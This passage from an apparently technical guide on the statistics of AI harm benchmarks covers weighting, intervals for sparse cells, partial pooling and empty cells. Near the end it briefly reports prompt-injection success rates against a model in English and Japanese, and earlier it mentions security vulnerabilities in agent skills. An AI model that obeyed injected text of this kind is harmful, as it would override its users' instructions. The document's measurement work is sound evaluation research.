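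**Representative prompts within each cell** are the harder requirement to meet, because weighting cannot correct for unrepresentative prompts inside a cell. The malicious users in v0.5 ask only basic questions, so their prompts cannot represent a skilled attacker at any weight. Song and Hong cite a similar result from a simulation of Korean election polls, where weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced systematic bias because those features explained too little of how people voted.

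Few studies can check their reweighted result against the true value. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a study of 31,132 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. Their automated detector flagged 8,126 of the skills (26.1%) as having at least one security vulnerability. They also categorized a sample of 1,218 to compare types of skill, and 471 of these (38.7%) were vulnerable.

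The sample was deliberately unrepresentative. Skills with bundled scripts made up 40% of it but only 11.5% of the full collection. Two online marketplaces each supplied half of the sample, although one supplied 64.4% of the full collection. Liu and colleagues corrected for both features by dividing each group's share of the full collection by its share of the sample. They then multiplied the two ratios to get each skill's weight. A skill from the smaller marketplace that had scripts received a weight of 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.21, while one from the larger marketplace that had no scripts received 1.29 × 1.48 = 1.91. Weighting lowered the vulnerable share from 38.7% to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% in the full collection.

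Other figures in the study cast doubt on this apparent success of reweighting. In the full collection, the detector flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of the rest. If the sampled skills had been typical of those two groups, a sample in which 40% of skills had scripts would have had a vulnerable share of about 31%, well below 38.7%. The even split between marketplaces could account for the other eight percentage points only if the marketplaces' rates differed by more than 50 points.

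A likelier explanation is that Liu and colleagues deliberately oversampled skills with rare kinds of vulnerability. This raises the rate inside each group, which weighting by scripts and marketplace cannot correct. Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that scripts are equally common in both marketplaces, so the close agreement may be partly luck. They left the rates for individual types of skill unweighted and warn that these overstate the true rates. For instance, the sample's 19.4% for documentation skills cannot be compared with the overall 26.1%.

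Post-stratification can also correct for prompts that drop out during preparation. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) examined whether writing style affects a model's score. The study used a language model to rewrite the questions in three benchmarks of reading, common sense and coding in the style of 1,200 invented people, then tested ten models on the rewrites. The rewriting model refused none of the prompts in one benchmark, 10% in another and 21% in the third. An automated check then removed rewrites that had lost the information needed to answer the question.

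If hard questions dropped out more often than easy ones, the remaining set would inflate every model's score. Truong and colleagues therefore calculated each original question's average score across the ten models and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored the surviving rewrites within each group, then averaged the group scores, weighting each by the group's share of the original benchmark. The original benchmark is the target population, so these shares are known exactly.

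The correction assumes that, among questions of similar difficulty, the surviving rewrites resemble the lost ones. That is reasonable for common-sense questions. It would be much less reasonable in a harm benchmark, where a rewriting model is likely to refuse the most dangerous requests, so the surviving rewrites may be milder than the lost ones. Matching on difficulty would not restore the missing dangerous requests.

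Truong and colleagues used pooled weighting, so each invented writer counted in proportion to the number of usable rewrites in that writer's style. The accuracy of one model, Qwen-3-32b, on the coding questions ranged from 12% to 18% depending on whose style the rewrites imitated. In a simulated coding leaderboard, different mixes of writers moved models by as many as 19 places, which a later section discusses.

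### Raking

Post-stratification requires a target share for every cell, but an analyst often knows only the totals for each factor, such as the share of requests per hazard and, separately, the share per persona. Raking uses these totals instead. The analyst scales the cells so that the hazard totals match their targets, then scales them again so that the persona totals match. The second step disturbs the hazard totals, so the analyst repeats both steps until all the totals match their targets.

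The method can go wrong in a benchmark like v0.5. As a hypothetical example using the hate and child sexual exploitation prompts, suppose the target population divides its requests evenly between the two hazards and 10% of its users are malicious.

| Share of total weight | Hate, typical | Hate, malicious | Child exploitation, typical | Child exploitation, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt counts | 2.5% | 90.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
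| After matching hazards | 1.3% | 48.7% | 17.6% | 32.4% |
| After matching personas | 6.3% | 6.0% | 83.7% | 4.0% |
| After repeating until both match | 40.6% | 9.4% | 49.4% | 0.6% |

In the last row, each hazard has half of the weight and malicious users have 10%, as intended. But malicious users make up 19% of the weight for hate and about 1% for child sexual exploitation. With the illustrative rates, hate scores 1.2% and child sexual exploitation scores 0.5%, although the model still behaves identically on both. Only the overall score, 0.85%, is correct.

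This happens because each step multiplies all the cells of one hazard, or all the cells of one persona, by the same number. The relationship between the two factors therefore stays as it was in the prompt counts, where the ratio of malicious to typical prompts is 20 times as high for hate as for child sexual exploitation. Pollsters usually want to keep such relationships, because age and region are linked in a good sample much as they are in the population. After Song and Hong raked their profiles to the register, the profiles were still 0.73 percentage points away from it. A table that matched all three totals but ignored every link between sex, age and province would have been 5.2 points away.

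In v0.5 the link between hazard and persona comes from repeated templates, so it is not evidence about real users. An analyst who has only totals would do better to start the raking from equal cells. In the example this gives cell weights of 45%, 5%, 45% and 5%, and both hazards score 0.85%. This approach assumes that malicious users are equally common under both hazards, which the analyst should state.

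### Rebalancing by removing prompts

An analyst can also change the weights by deleting prompts from the largest cells. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested this on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness, using 36 models from five families. They grouped each benchmark's questions into clusters for which the model's predicted answers followed similar patterns. They then calculated a figure called Harmony, which is meant to show whether the pooled score fairly summarizes the clusters.

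For a cluster with share *w* of the questions and score *p*, the calculation begins with its closeness to the pooled score μ:

closeness = exp(−((*p* − μ)/*b*)²),

where *b* grows with the typical spread of the cluster scores and has a minimum of two percentage points. Each cluster's share is multiplied by its closeness, and the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Harmony is the entropy of the result, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread, divided by its largest possible value. It runs from 0, when one cluster dominates, to 1, when all the products are equal.

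The formula also works for cells that people have defined, such as personas. With the illustrative rates and the v0.5 counts, Harmony is about 0.04 for hate and 0.79 for child sexual exploitation. The low value for hate correctly indicates that the hate score is almost entirely a score for malicious users.

A high value is less informative. With two cells of equal size, both rates are equally far from their average, so Harmony is always 1, even if a model responds unsafely to every malicious prompt and to no typical ones. In general, *b* widens as the rates spread out, so Harmony depends much more on the pattern of the differences than on their size, which makes it more useful for detecting lopsided benchmarks than uneven models.

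Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed between 5% and 50% of the questions, choosing ones that closely resembled others and cutting the most from the benchmarks with the lowest Harmony. Average accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks that had started with high Harmony, such as the reading test BoolQ. On those with low Harmony, such as the medical test PubMedQA, it often changed by a statistically significant amount. The same pattern appeared when they removed an equal share from every benchmark, so the heavier cuts to low-Harmony benchmarks do not explain it. The number of redundant questions had been affecting the pooled scores.

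Uzunoğlu and colleagues present the deletions as a diagnostic test and do not recommend them for building benchmarks. Balancing the two hate cells in v0.5 by deletion would discard 25,810 of the 26,530 malicious prompts, including most of those that show whether a model treats protected groups differently. Weighting the cells would change the balance just as well without discarding any data.

### Equal weights or usage weights

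The main argument for usage weights is that people take an unsafe rate to describe actual use. Someone who learns that a model is unsafe 2.25% of the time will probably imagine two or three bad responses in every hundred conversations. An equal-weight score doesn't justify that interpretation, because malicious users don't make up half of any real population.

An equally weighted mean also depends on how the builders divided the prompts into categories. The reference model's plain mean over the seven v0.5 hazards is 1.1%. With the same prompts and responses, it would have been 1.3% if the builders had split sex-related crimes into two hazards, each with a 3.0% rate. It would have been 0.9% if they had merged sex-related crimes with child sexual exploitation, which has the same number of prompts. Usage weights avoid this problem because splitting a category also splits its share of requests.

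The strongest argument against usage weights is that they can hide the most important failures. Suppose that 1% of the people asking about a hazard are malicious. With the illustrative rates, the usage-weighted score is 0.54%. If a developer halves the unsafe rate for malicious users, from 4% to 2%, that score falls only to 0.52%, while the equal-weight score falls from 2.25% to 1.25%. A benchmark meant to test whether a model helps people who intend harm needs a score that responds to this kind of improvement. Multiplying usage by severity would give rare but serious cases more weight, but it requires a severity scale that people can agree on.

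Usage can also change in response to the model. A malicious user who meets a refusal may reword the request, and one who finds a weak point may return to it and tell others. The share of requests in that cell would then rise because the model is unsafe there, and weights from last year's traffic would understate the risk.

Data are also lacking. Vidgen and colleagues wrote their prompts to resemble plausible conversations but warn that they could match real use quite poorly, because the team had no reliable data about AI harms. They planned to use collections of real conversations in later versions. Such collections, or a company's own logs, could give reasonable estimates for hazard and language, since both are visible in the text.

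The persona behind a request is usually not visible. Vidgen and colleagues cite "What games do 15 year old boys like?", which could come from a parent buying a present or from someone planning abuse. They left such ambiguous requests out of the benchmark, but real traffic includes them. An automated filter would not reliably identify the malicious ones either. If one request in a thousand were malicious and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about ten harmless requests for every malicious one.

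Any usage weight for persona is currently largely a guess, so a single usage-weighted score would look more precise than it is. Equal weights over a fixed pair of personas are the better default for comparing hazards, provided that every hazard has both. In v0.5, this means comparing six hazards and reporting the suicide and self-harm hazard separately. Builders can make the comparison easier by scoring each persona first and then combining the scores. Vidgen and colleagues expected to need an additional step of this kind in later versions.

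For claims about use, an analyst can report the score over a range of malicious shares. With the illustrative rates, the score is 0.54% if 1% of users are malicious, 0.85% if 10% are and 1.2% if 20% are. A regulator with a limit of 1.5% could accept the model on this evidence without knowing the true share, as long as the share is below about 29%. With a limit of 0.7%, the decision would depend on whether the share is below 6%, and better usage data would be worth collecting.

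Analysts should fix their weights before seeing the results and publish the cell rates alongside the score. Someone who picks the weights afterwards can obtain any score between the lowest and highest cell rates, which are 0.5% and 4% in this example.

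## Estimating unsafe rates in cells with few prompts

The calculations so far have treated each cell's unsafe rate as known, but in a cell with few prompts the measured rate is only a rough estimate. The error is easiest to overlook when the result looks good. A model that gives no unsafe responses to 20 prompts has a measured rate of 0%, but a model with a true rate of 5% would produce the same result 36% of the time.

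### What a clean result rules out

If a model's true unsafe rate is π and the prompts are independent, the model answers all *n* of them safely with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. When there are no unsafe answers, the exact 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 20 prompts, the limit is 13.9%. For larger cells, it is approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

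| Independent prompts, none unsafe | 95% upper limit | A cell with about this many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | One of AIR-BENCH's 314 finest categories, in one version |
| 20 | 14% | |
| 50 | 5.8% | One hazard and persona in AILuminate's public sample |
| 500 | 0.6% | One hazard and persona in AILuminate's official dataset |
| 720 | 0.4% | Any typical-user cell in v0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | One hazard in AILuminate's official dataset |

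The last column matches cells by prompt count only. Where several prompts share a seed, the true limit is higher.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests and finds that ruling out a 1% harm rate takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes 2,995. The cutoff for the "low risk" grade in v0.5 is 0.1%, but five of the seven hazards in v0.5 have fewer than 2,995 prompts. A model could earn the grade on those five with a perfect record, and its true harm rate could still plausibly be above the cutoff.

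Kaur also asks how much a clean result should shift belief between two rates. Twenty clean prompts are about three times as likely if the true rate is 5% as if it is 10%, so they are real evidence against the higher rate. But they are only 1.1 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. Raising that ratio to ten would take 458 clean prompts.

Cells with few prompts are much better for detecting high unsafe rates than low ones. If 12 of 20 responses are unsafe, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%, and even the lower bound is high enough to show that the model has a problem.

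### Choosing an interval

The usual 95% interval for a share comes from the normal distribution:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The 95% Wald interval fails when the measured unsafe rate is near zero, because it uses that rate to estimate its own error. When the measured rate is 0, the estimated error is also 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the condition under which the lower end of the interval falls below zero. With 20 prompts, this happens at any nonzero measured rate under 16%.

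The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It contains every possible true rate π for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from π instead of *p*. Writing *z* for 1.96, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as extreme as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time.

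| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 unsafe of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 unsafe of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |

The exact upper limit for a cell with no unsafe responses is 16.8% here and 13.9% above because the interval here is two-sided and allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the limit above is one-sided and puts the whole 5% at the top. Either is acceptable if the analyst states which was used.

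Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Their simulated models had true success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the interval should miss more often on harm benchmarks, where most rates are close to zero. If the true unsafe rate is 2%, 13% of tests with 100 prompts will produce no unsafe responses, and the normal interval will miss the true rate in all of them.

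Recent studies advise against the normal interval but disagree on what should replace it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval and consider the exact interval too wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) favors the Agresti–Coull interval, a slightly wider relative of Wilson. It found that Wilson's coverage usually stayed within 2.5 points of the intended 95% but fell to 89% in one extreme case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. Coverage would fall equally at a 5% unsafe rate because Wilson treats safe and unsafe responses symmetrically.

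For a harm benchmark, the Wilson interval is a good default for charts that show many cells. The exact limit is better for claiming that a rate is below some threshold, because it is conservative.

### Prompts that share a seed

All these intervals assume that prompts are independent, but prompts from the same seed tend to get the same result. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. It is 0 if the seed makes no difference to the result and 1 if every prompt from a seed gets the same result.

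The variance of a total over *m* prompts from one seed contains *m* terms for single prompts and *m*(*m* − 1) terms for pairs, each of which is ρ times as large. Dividing by the variance for independent prompts gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The effective number of prompts is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. It equals the actual number of prompts divided by the design effect. The malicious hate cell in v0.5 has 26,530 prompts, or about 408 per fragment. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, its design effect is about 42, so its effective number of prompts is roughly 640.

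| ρ (illustrative) | Hate, malicious user | Hate, typical user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26,530 | 720 |
| 0.01 | 5,200 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 640 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 67 |
| 1 | 65 | 35 |

When ρ is 0.1, the malicious cell provides less than three times as much information as the typical one. More templates would not help, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of fragments divided by ρ, which is 650 here.

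Even 640 is somewhat too high, because the formula assumes that every seed has the same number of prompts. In this cell, the 50 activities average 528 prompts each and the 15 viewpoints average only eight. The usual correction replaces *m* with the sum of the squared seed sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. This raises *m* to 526 and lowers the effective number to about 500.

If the average unsafe rate is 4%, a ρ of 0.1 means that the rates for individual seeds have a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Most seeds would almost never produce an unsafe response, and a few would do so often. That seems plausible for a harm benchmark, but an analyst should estimate ρ from the responses instead of assuming it.

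The clustered standard error allows for seeds without requiring a choice of ρ. For each pair of responses with the same seed, it multiplies their deviations from the mean and adds the product to the ordinary variance. If no response is unsafe, every deviation is zero, so the standard error is zero too. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, intervals based on it also had the wrong coverage when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model in which each cluster had its own success rate achieved the right coverage at every size they tried, but the test favoured that model because they had used it to generate the data.

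When a cell has no unsafe responses, the analyst has to take ρ from other cells or report a range. If the 26,530 prompts were independent, the upper limit on the unsafe rate would be 0.01%, but with 640 effective prompts it is about 0.5%. Counting seeds instead of prompts avoids the need for ρ, but it measures something different, the share of fragments that would produce an unsafe response in at least one template. If none of 65 fragments did so, that share is probably below 4.5%.

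### The precision of a weighted score

Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of prompts. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard formula, in which each prompt has its own weight:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

When the weights are equal, the effective number of prompts is the same as the actual number. If the two hate cells in v0.5 each get half of the total weight, each typical prompt counts about 37 times as much as a malicious one, and the 27,250 prompts have an effective number of about 2,800.

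| Weights for the hate score | Effective prompts, ignoring seeds | With ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half typical, half malicious | 2,800 | 700 |
| 90% typical, 10% malicious | 890 | 300 |

The second row uses the hypothetical usage mix from the previous section. With those weights, the score is hardly more precise than the estimate from the typical-user cell alone.

Kish's formula assumes that responses vary equally in every cell. This is rarely true of unsafe rates, because results vary less when the rate is close to zero. With the illustrative rates of 0.5% and 4%, the formula gives a standard error of 0.28 points for the equal-weight score of 2.25% if the prompts are independent. Adding up *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the two cells and taking the square root gives 0.14 points. Kish's formula is therefore useful for judging a set of weights before testing any model, and the sum over cells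 is better afterwards, provided that no cell has a measured rate of zero.

### Partial pooling

When cells have few prompts, their observed unsafe rates vary more than their true rates. If each of the 182 cells with prompts in v0.5 had 20 independent prompts and a true unsafe rate of 4%, about 80 would show no unsafe responses and about eight would show a rate of 15% or more. Any ranking of the cells by these observed rates would reflect only chance.

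Replacing every cell rate with the overall average would remove the noise, but also any real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise: it estimates each cell from both its own data and related cells, and relies more on the related cells when the cell is thin. In the simplest version,

estimate = (*u* + *k* × *p*₀) / (*n* + *k*),

where *u* is the number of unsafe responses, *p*₀ is the average rate in related cells, and *k* determines how strongly the estimate moves towards that average. The cell's own rate has a weight of *n*/(*n* + *k*). This movement is called shrinkage.

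The value of *k* depends on how much the true rates of related cells differ, after allowing for chance. If the variance of those rates is σ², then *k* = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/σ² − 1, so *k* is large when the rates are nearly identical. The next table uses an invented average *p*₀ of 4% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points, which give *k* = 40.

| Unsafe responses | Raw rate | Wilson interval from the cell alone | Weight of the cell's own rate | Partially pooled estimate |
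|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% | 33% | 2.7% |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% | 33% | 6.0% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% | 33% | 19% |
| 50 of 500 | 10% | 8% to 13% | 93% | 9.6% |

The clean cell's estimate is no longer zero. Two cells with the same raw rate of 10% also get different estimates, because one has 25 times as many prompts.

A logistic mixed model does this for several factors at once. It describes the log-odds of an unsafe response, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as a sum:

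log-odds = baseline + hazard + persona + style + language + interactions + seed.

Any log-odds value converts to a rate between 0% and 100%, so the predicted rates stay in that range. The interactions include pairwise effects, such as hazard with language, and a separate effect for each full cell. The seed effect accounts for prompts with a common origin.

The model treats the effects in each group, such as all the hazard-by-language effects, as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and estimates its standard deviation from the data. If there are few Hindi fraud prompts with malicious users, the model shrinks the estimate for that cell towards the rate predicted from the results for Hindi, fraud and malicious users together, instead of towards the overall average. If that prediction is 4% and the cell effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, a typical cell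 would have an unsafe rate between about 2.5% and 6.4%.

A factor with only two or three levels, such as persona, provides too little information to estimate a standard deviation across its levels, so analysts usually give each level a coefficient without shrinkage.

The fitted model predicts a rate for every cell, and the analyst can combine these rates using any of the weights in the previous section. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) does this for search models tested on 30 datasets with very different numbers of queries. If the model uses log-odds, the analyst should convert each cell's prediction to a rate before averaging. The average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 4.8%.

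### Mixed models in recent evaluations

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) analysed 29,923 results from agent leaderboards. They covered nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions. The benchmarks and scaffolds formed 21 pairs, so testing every model with each pair would have made 1,134 combinations. Only 287 had data, which left many more gaps than most harm benchmarks have.

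They fitted a logistic mixed model with effects for models, scaffolds, benchmarks, tasks and many of their interactions. Their main projections assumed equal numbers in each condition. For the real leaderboard, they calculated the error using each condition's actual share as its weight.

Averaging a score over two equally weighted personas halves the variance caused by a model's weakness with a particular persona. With other weights, the variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. The pooled hate score in v0.5 has weights of 97.4% and 2.6%, so that sum is 0.95. This is equivalent to averaging over 1.05 equally weighted personas, so the score gets almost none of the benefit of testing both.

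Some evidence suggests that the pooled estimates were more accurate as well as smoother. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with results from four outside benchmarks. Agreement averaged 0.79 for the pooled estimates and 0.46 for plain average scores, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. However, three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, and the uncertainty intervals for the improvement all included zero.

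Partial pooling was much less useful for predicting single cells. Hardy and colleagues checked how well their statistical model predicted each result without using that result. The check was unreliable for only 21 results, but 19 of those were the sole result for an AI model on a given task. They conclude that sparse cells mainly limit predictions for individual cells, while the broad patterns are stable.

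Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used a different statistical model for a similar problem in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of whether AI helps novices with biology tasks. They analysed features of participants' written responses by experimental condition and benchmark. Each combination of condition and benchmark had its own coefficient, so no cell's estimate depended on assuming that the two factors' effects are additive.

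This approach fails when every outcome in a group is the same. The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, and fitting software either stops or returns a huge, meaningless coefficient. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked for questions whose outcomes in a condition were all 0 or all 1, and switched to ridge regression when they found any. Ridge regression is a form of shrinkage that penalises large coefficients, which keeps them finite.

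They also dropped questions with fewer than ten responses or five participants, and benchmarks with fewer than eight remaining questions. These rules make the estimates more stable, but in a harm benchmark they would delete the cells that need attention. Their check on weights is easier to recommend. They gave each question equal weight in the main analysis, then repeated the analysis weighting questions by number of responses.

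Language is a natural factor for partial pooling because analysts know a lot about how languages are related. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) modelled the accuracy of seven models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. Features such as script, language family and the amount of available text explained 79% of the variance between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks. If unsafe rates followed a similar pattern, analysts could shrink the estimate for a cell with few prompts towards the rates for similar languages instead of the average across all languages. The results also show why the statistical model should include interactions, since the interaction between benchmark and model accounted for 46% of the variance on reasoning tasks, more than the overall differences between models did.

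Fairness researchers face the same problem with small groups defined by several attributes, such as older women with a particular accent. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a regression method for estimating performance in these groups. *SureMap* (2024) starts from a normal distribution of group effects and tunes it with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates a method's average squared error without the true values. With data from one task, SureMap was about as accurate as strong existing methods, and clearly more accurate in some tests with intersecting groups. Adding data from even one other task made it more accurate. In a harm benchmark, the added data could be other models' results on the same cells.

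### Whether shrinkage hides a dangerous cell

All these methods aim for small errors on average, but safety analysts often care more about the worst cell. In the third row of the shrinkage table, a model that responded unsafely to half of the prompts in a cell has a pooled estimate of 19%. If the true rate is 50%, the good results in other cells have led the analyst to understate a serious failure.

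This can happen because dangerous cells may be unlike their neighbours. A model might refuse fraud requests in every language except one that its safety training barely covered. A mixed model with an interaction term would detect this exception if the cell had enough prompts. With 20 prompts, much of the difference would be treated as chance, and without an interaction term the mixed model could not represent the exception at all. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge a similar effect in their results. When they fitted each benchmark separately, strong shrinkage compressed the differences between models, and the resulting rankings had little in common with the published ones.

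Raw rates alone are not a safe alternative, since they produced eight false alarms among 182 identical cells. It is better to publish the raw count and the cell's own interval beside every pooled estimate. For the cell with 10 unsafe responses, the interval from the cell alone is 30% to 70%, while the pooled model's interval is roughly 10% to 30%. The two intervals barely touch, so the analyst can see that the cell does not fit the model's assumptions.

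*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports both raw and pooled estimates from a randomised trial. In the trial, 4 of 77 people with access to AI completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of 76 people without it. The raw ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A model that pooled information across tasks estimated the ratio at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

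The pooled estimate therefore pointed in the opposite direction from the raw one, and seeing only one would have misled readers. Hong and colleagues plotted both. When they tried other statistical models, the overall effect was fairly consistent but the estimates for individual tasks differed. The same check would be worthwhile for any harm benchmark, because a cell estimate that depends heavily on the choice of statistical model mostly reflects that model's assumptions.

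An analyst can reduce the risk further by replacing the normal distribution of cell effects with one that allows more extreme values, so that outlying cells shrink less. For severe hazards, an analyst can also reasonably base decisions on the cell's own upper limit and use the pooled estimates only to describe general patterns. This will produce some false alarms, but they usually do much less harm than overlooking a dangerous cell.

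Publishing both the cell's own estimate and the pooled estimate helps little when the cell has very few prompts. If one of six prompts gets an unsafe response, the interval based on that cell alone runs from 3% to 56%. The pooled estimate, using the same invented values as before, is 5.7%, but 87% of its weight comes from other cells. Finding out whether such a cell is dangerous requires testing it with more prompts.

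## What can be said about a combination with no prompts

When a cell has no prompts, partial pooling gives its own data a weight of zero. Any estimate for that cell comes from other cells and an assumption about how they relate to it. Testing that assumption directly would require results from prompts in the empty cell.

### When a score is estimable

A score is estimable if some weighted sum of the true rates in filled cells equals the score for every set of true rates that the assumed statistical model allows. Whether a score is estimable therefore depends on the statistical model as well as on the prompts.

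The model with the fewest assumptions gives each cell its own rate, unrelated to the others. Under this model, the equal-weight score for hate in MLCommons v0.5 is the mean of the rates for typical, malicious and vulnerable users. The cell for vulnerable users has no prompts, and its rate cannot be derived from the other rates. The score is therefore not estimable, and adding prompts to the filled cells would not change this.

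Even when one combination has no prompts, some comparisons can still be estimated, such as the difference between malicious and typical users under hate, because both of those cells contain prompts. LaMotte (2024), in *Essential Properties of Type III\* Methods*, calls what can still be estimated the "estimable part" of a set of comparisons.

A stronger assumption makes more scores estimable. The additive model has no interaction:

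rate = baseline + hazard effect + persona effect.

Under this model, moving from a typical to a vulnerable user adds the same number of percentage points under every hazard. The missing rate for hate is then

rate(hate, vulnerable) = rate(hate, typical) + rate(suicide, vulnerable) − rate(suicide, typical).

The three cells used for the prediction all contain prompts. If the typical user's rate is 0.5% for hate and 0.5% for suicide and self-harm, and the vulnerable user's rate for suicide and self-harm is 3% (invented figures), then the vulnerable user's predicted rate for hate is also 3%.

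### Connected tables

The additive model can fill an empty cell only if the filled cells are connected. An analyst can check a two-factor table by hand, starting at any filled cell, moving to any other filled cell in the same row or column, and repeating. The table is connected if these moves can reach every filled cell and no row or column is completely empty. *Deconstructing Type III* (LaMotte, 2017) cites connected designs as a well-known case in which empty cells do not affect what an additive model can estimate.

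The v0.5 table is connected because the typical-user column has prompts for all seven hazards. The path from malicious-user hate prompts to vulnerable-user prompts runs across to typical-user hate prompts, down to typical-user prompts about suicide and self-harm, and across to vulnerable users. Every path to the vulnerable users passes through that second typical-user cell, which holds 720 prompts, or 1.7% of the benchmark. Without it, the table would split into two unconnected parts, and no comparison between vulnerable users and other users could be estimated, even if the factors did not interact.

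A connected table can still be a weak basis for prediction. For v0.5, the additive model has nine unknowns: a baseline, six differences between hazards and two between personas. The 14 filled cells leave five independent checks on the assumption of no interaction. All five come from comparing typical with malicious users across the six hazards that have both. All six predictions for vulnerable users rely on the assumption that being a vulnerable user has the same effect under every hazard, which none of these checks tests.

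The check by hand is not enough when there are three or more factors. The earlier example of two hazards, two personas and two styles had prompts in four of its eight cells. Those four rates are just enough to determine a baseline and three effects. If the builders had also left out the malicious user's direct questions about hate, every pair table would still be connected, but three rates cannot determine four unknowns. For larger designs, the analyst can use software to compute the rank of the model matrix, which is the number of independent quantities that the filled cells determine. The rank has to equal the number of unknowns in the model.

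### The choice of scale

Even in a connected table with no interaction, the estimate for an empty cell depends on the scale the analyst chooses for adding effects. The rates in this table are invented.

| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2% | 4% |
| Hate | 6% | Empty |

On the percentage scale, malicious users raise the rate of unsafe responses to fraud prompts by 2 points, so the missing rate for malicious hate prompts is 6% + 2% = 8%. On the log-odds scale, the odds of an unsafe response are 0.0204 for typical fraud prompts, 0.0417 for malicious fraud prompts and 0.0638 for typical hate prompts. The missing odds are 0.0638 × 0.0417 / 0.0204 = 0.130, or a rate of 11.5%.

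Both models fit the three filled cells perfectly, so the data cannot show which one is right. Another thousand prompts in each filled cell would make both predictions more precise but would not close the gap between them. The equal-weight score for hate is 7% under one model and 8.8% under the other, so whether the AI system meets an 8% limit depends on the scale.

The two scales' predictions differ more as the effects grow. If the rates in the three filled cells are 2%, 10% and 10%, the percentage scale gives 18% for the empty cell and the log-odds scale gives 38%. The percentage scale can also give an impossible rate. For example, if the typical and malicious rates for fraud are 6% and 4% and the typical rate for hate is 1%, the predicted malicious rate for hate is −1%. The log-odds scale avoids impossible rates, but its predictions can still be wrong.

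### Evidence that hazard and language interact

Adding a language to a benchmark adds a cell for every combination of the other factors, and builders may not be able to translate every prompt. Filling the gaps with an additive model would require each language to have about the same effect under every hazard, but the best available evidence suggests that it does not.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests run by government AI safety institutes and similar offices from several countries. The tests covered two open models, ten languages and five harm categories. One category was prompt injection, in which text in a prompt is meant to override the model's instructions. Japan's team compared results in English and Japanese, using an automated evaluator.

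| Result for one of the two models | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompt injections | 26.3% | 63.7% |
| Unacceptable responses about private or sensitive information | 10.4% | 8.3% |

If the bottom-right cell had been empty, the additive model would have predicted a rate of 48% on the percentage scale and 36% on the log-odds scale. The measured rate was 8.3%.

The 8.3% rate comes from only 48 prompts, so its Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 20%. The evaluator may also have been too lenient. On a separate set of 400 Japanese responses from one model, it labeled 41 unacceptable, while human annotators labeled 81. Even if the 8.3% were doubled, it would be far below either prediction.

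Averaged over all the tasks, results in French and English differed by only about one percentage point, but this average hides an interaction between language and task. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private information, and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection. The private-information set had only 36 prompts, so the French advantage is two or three responses per model and could be chance. The disadvantage on prompt injection is 20 to 25 responses out of 251, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

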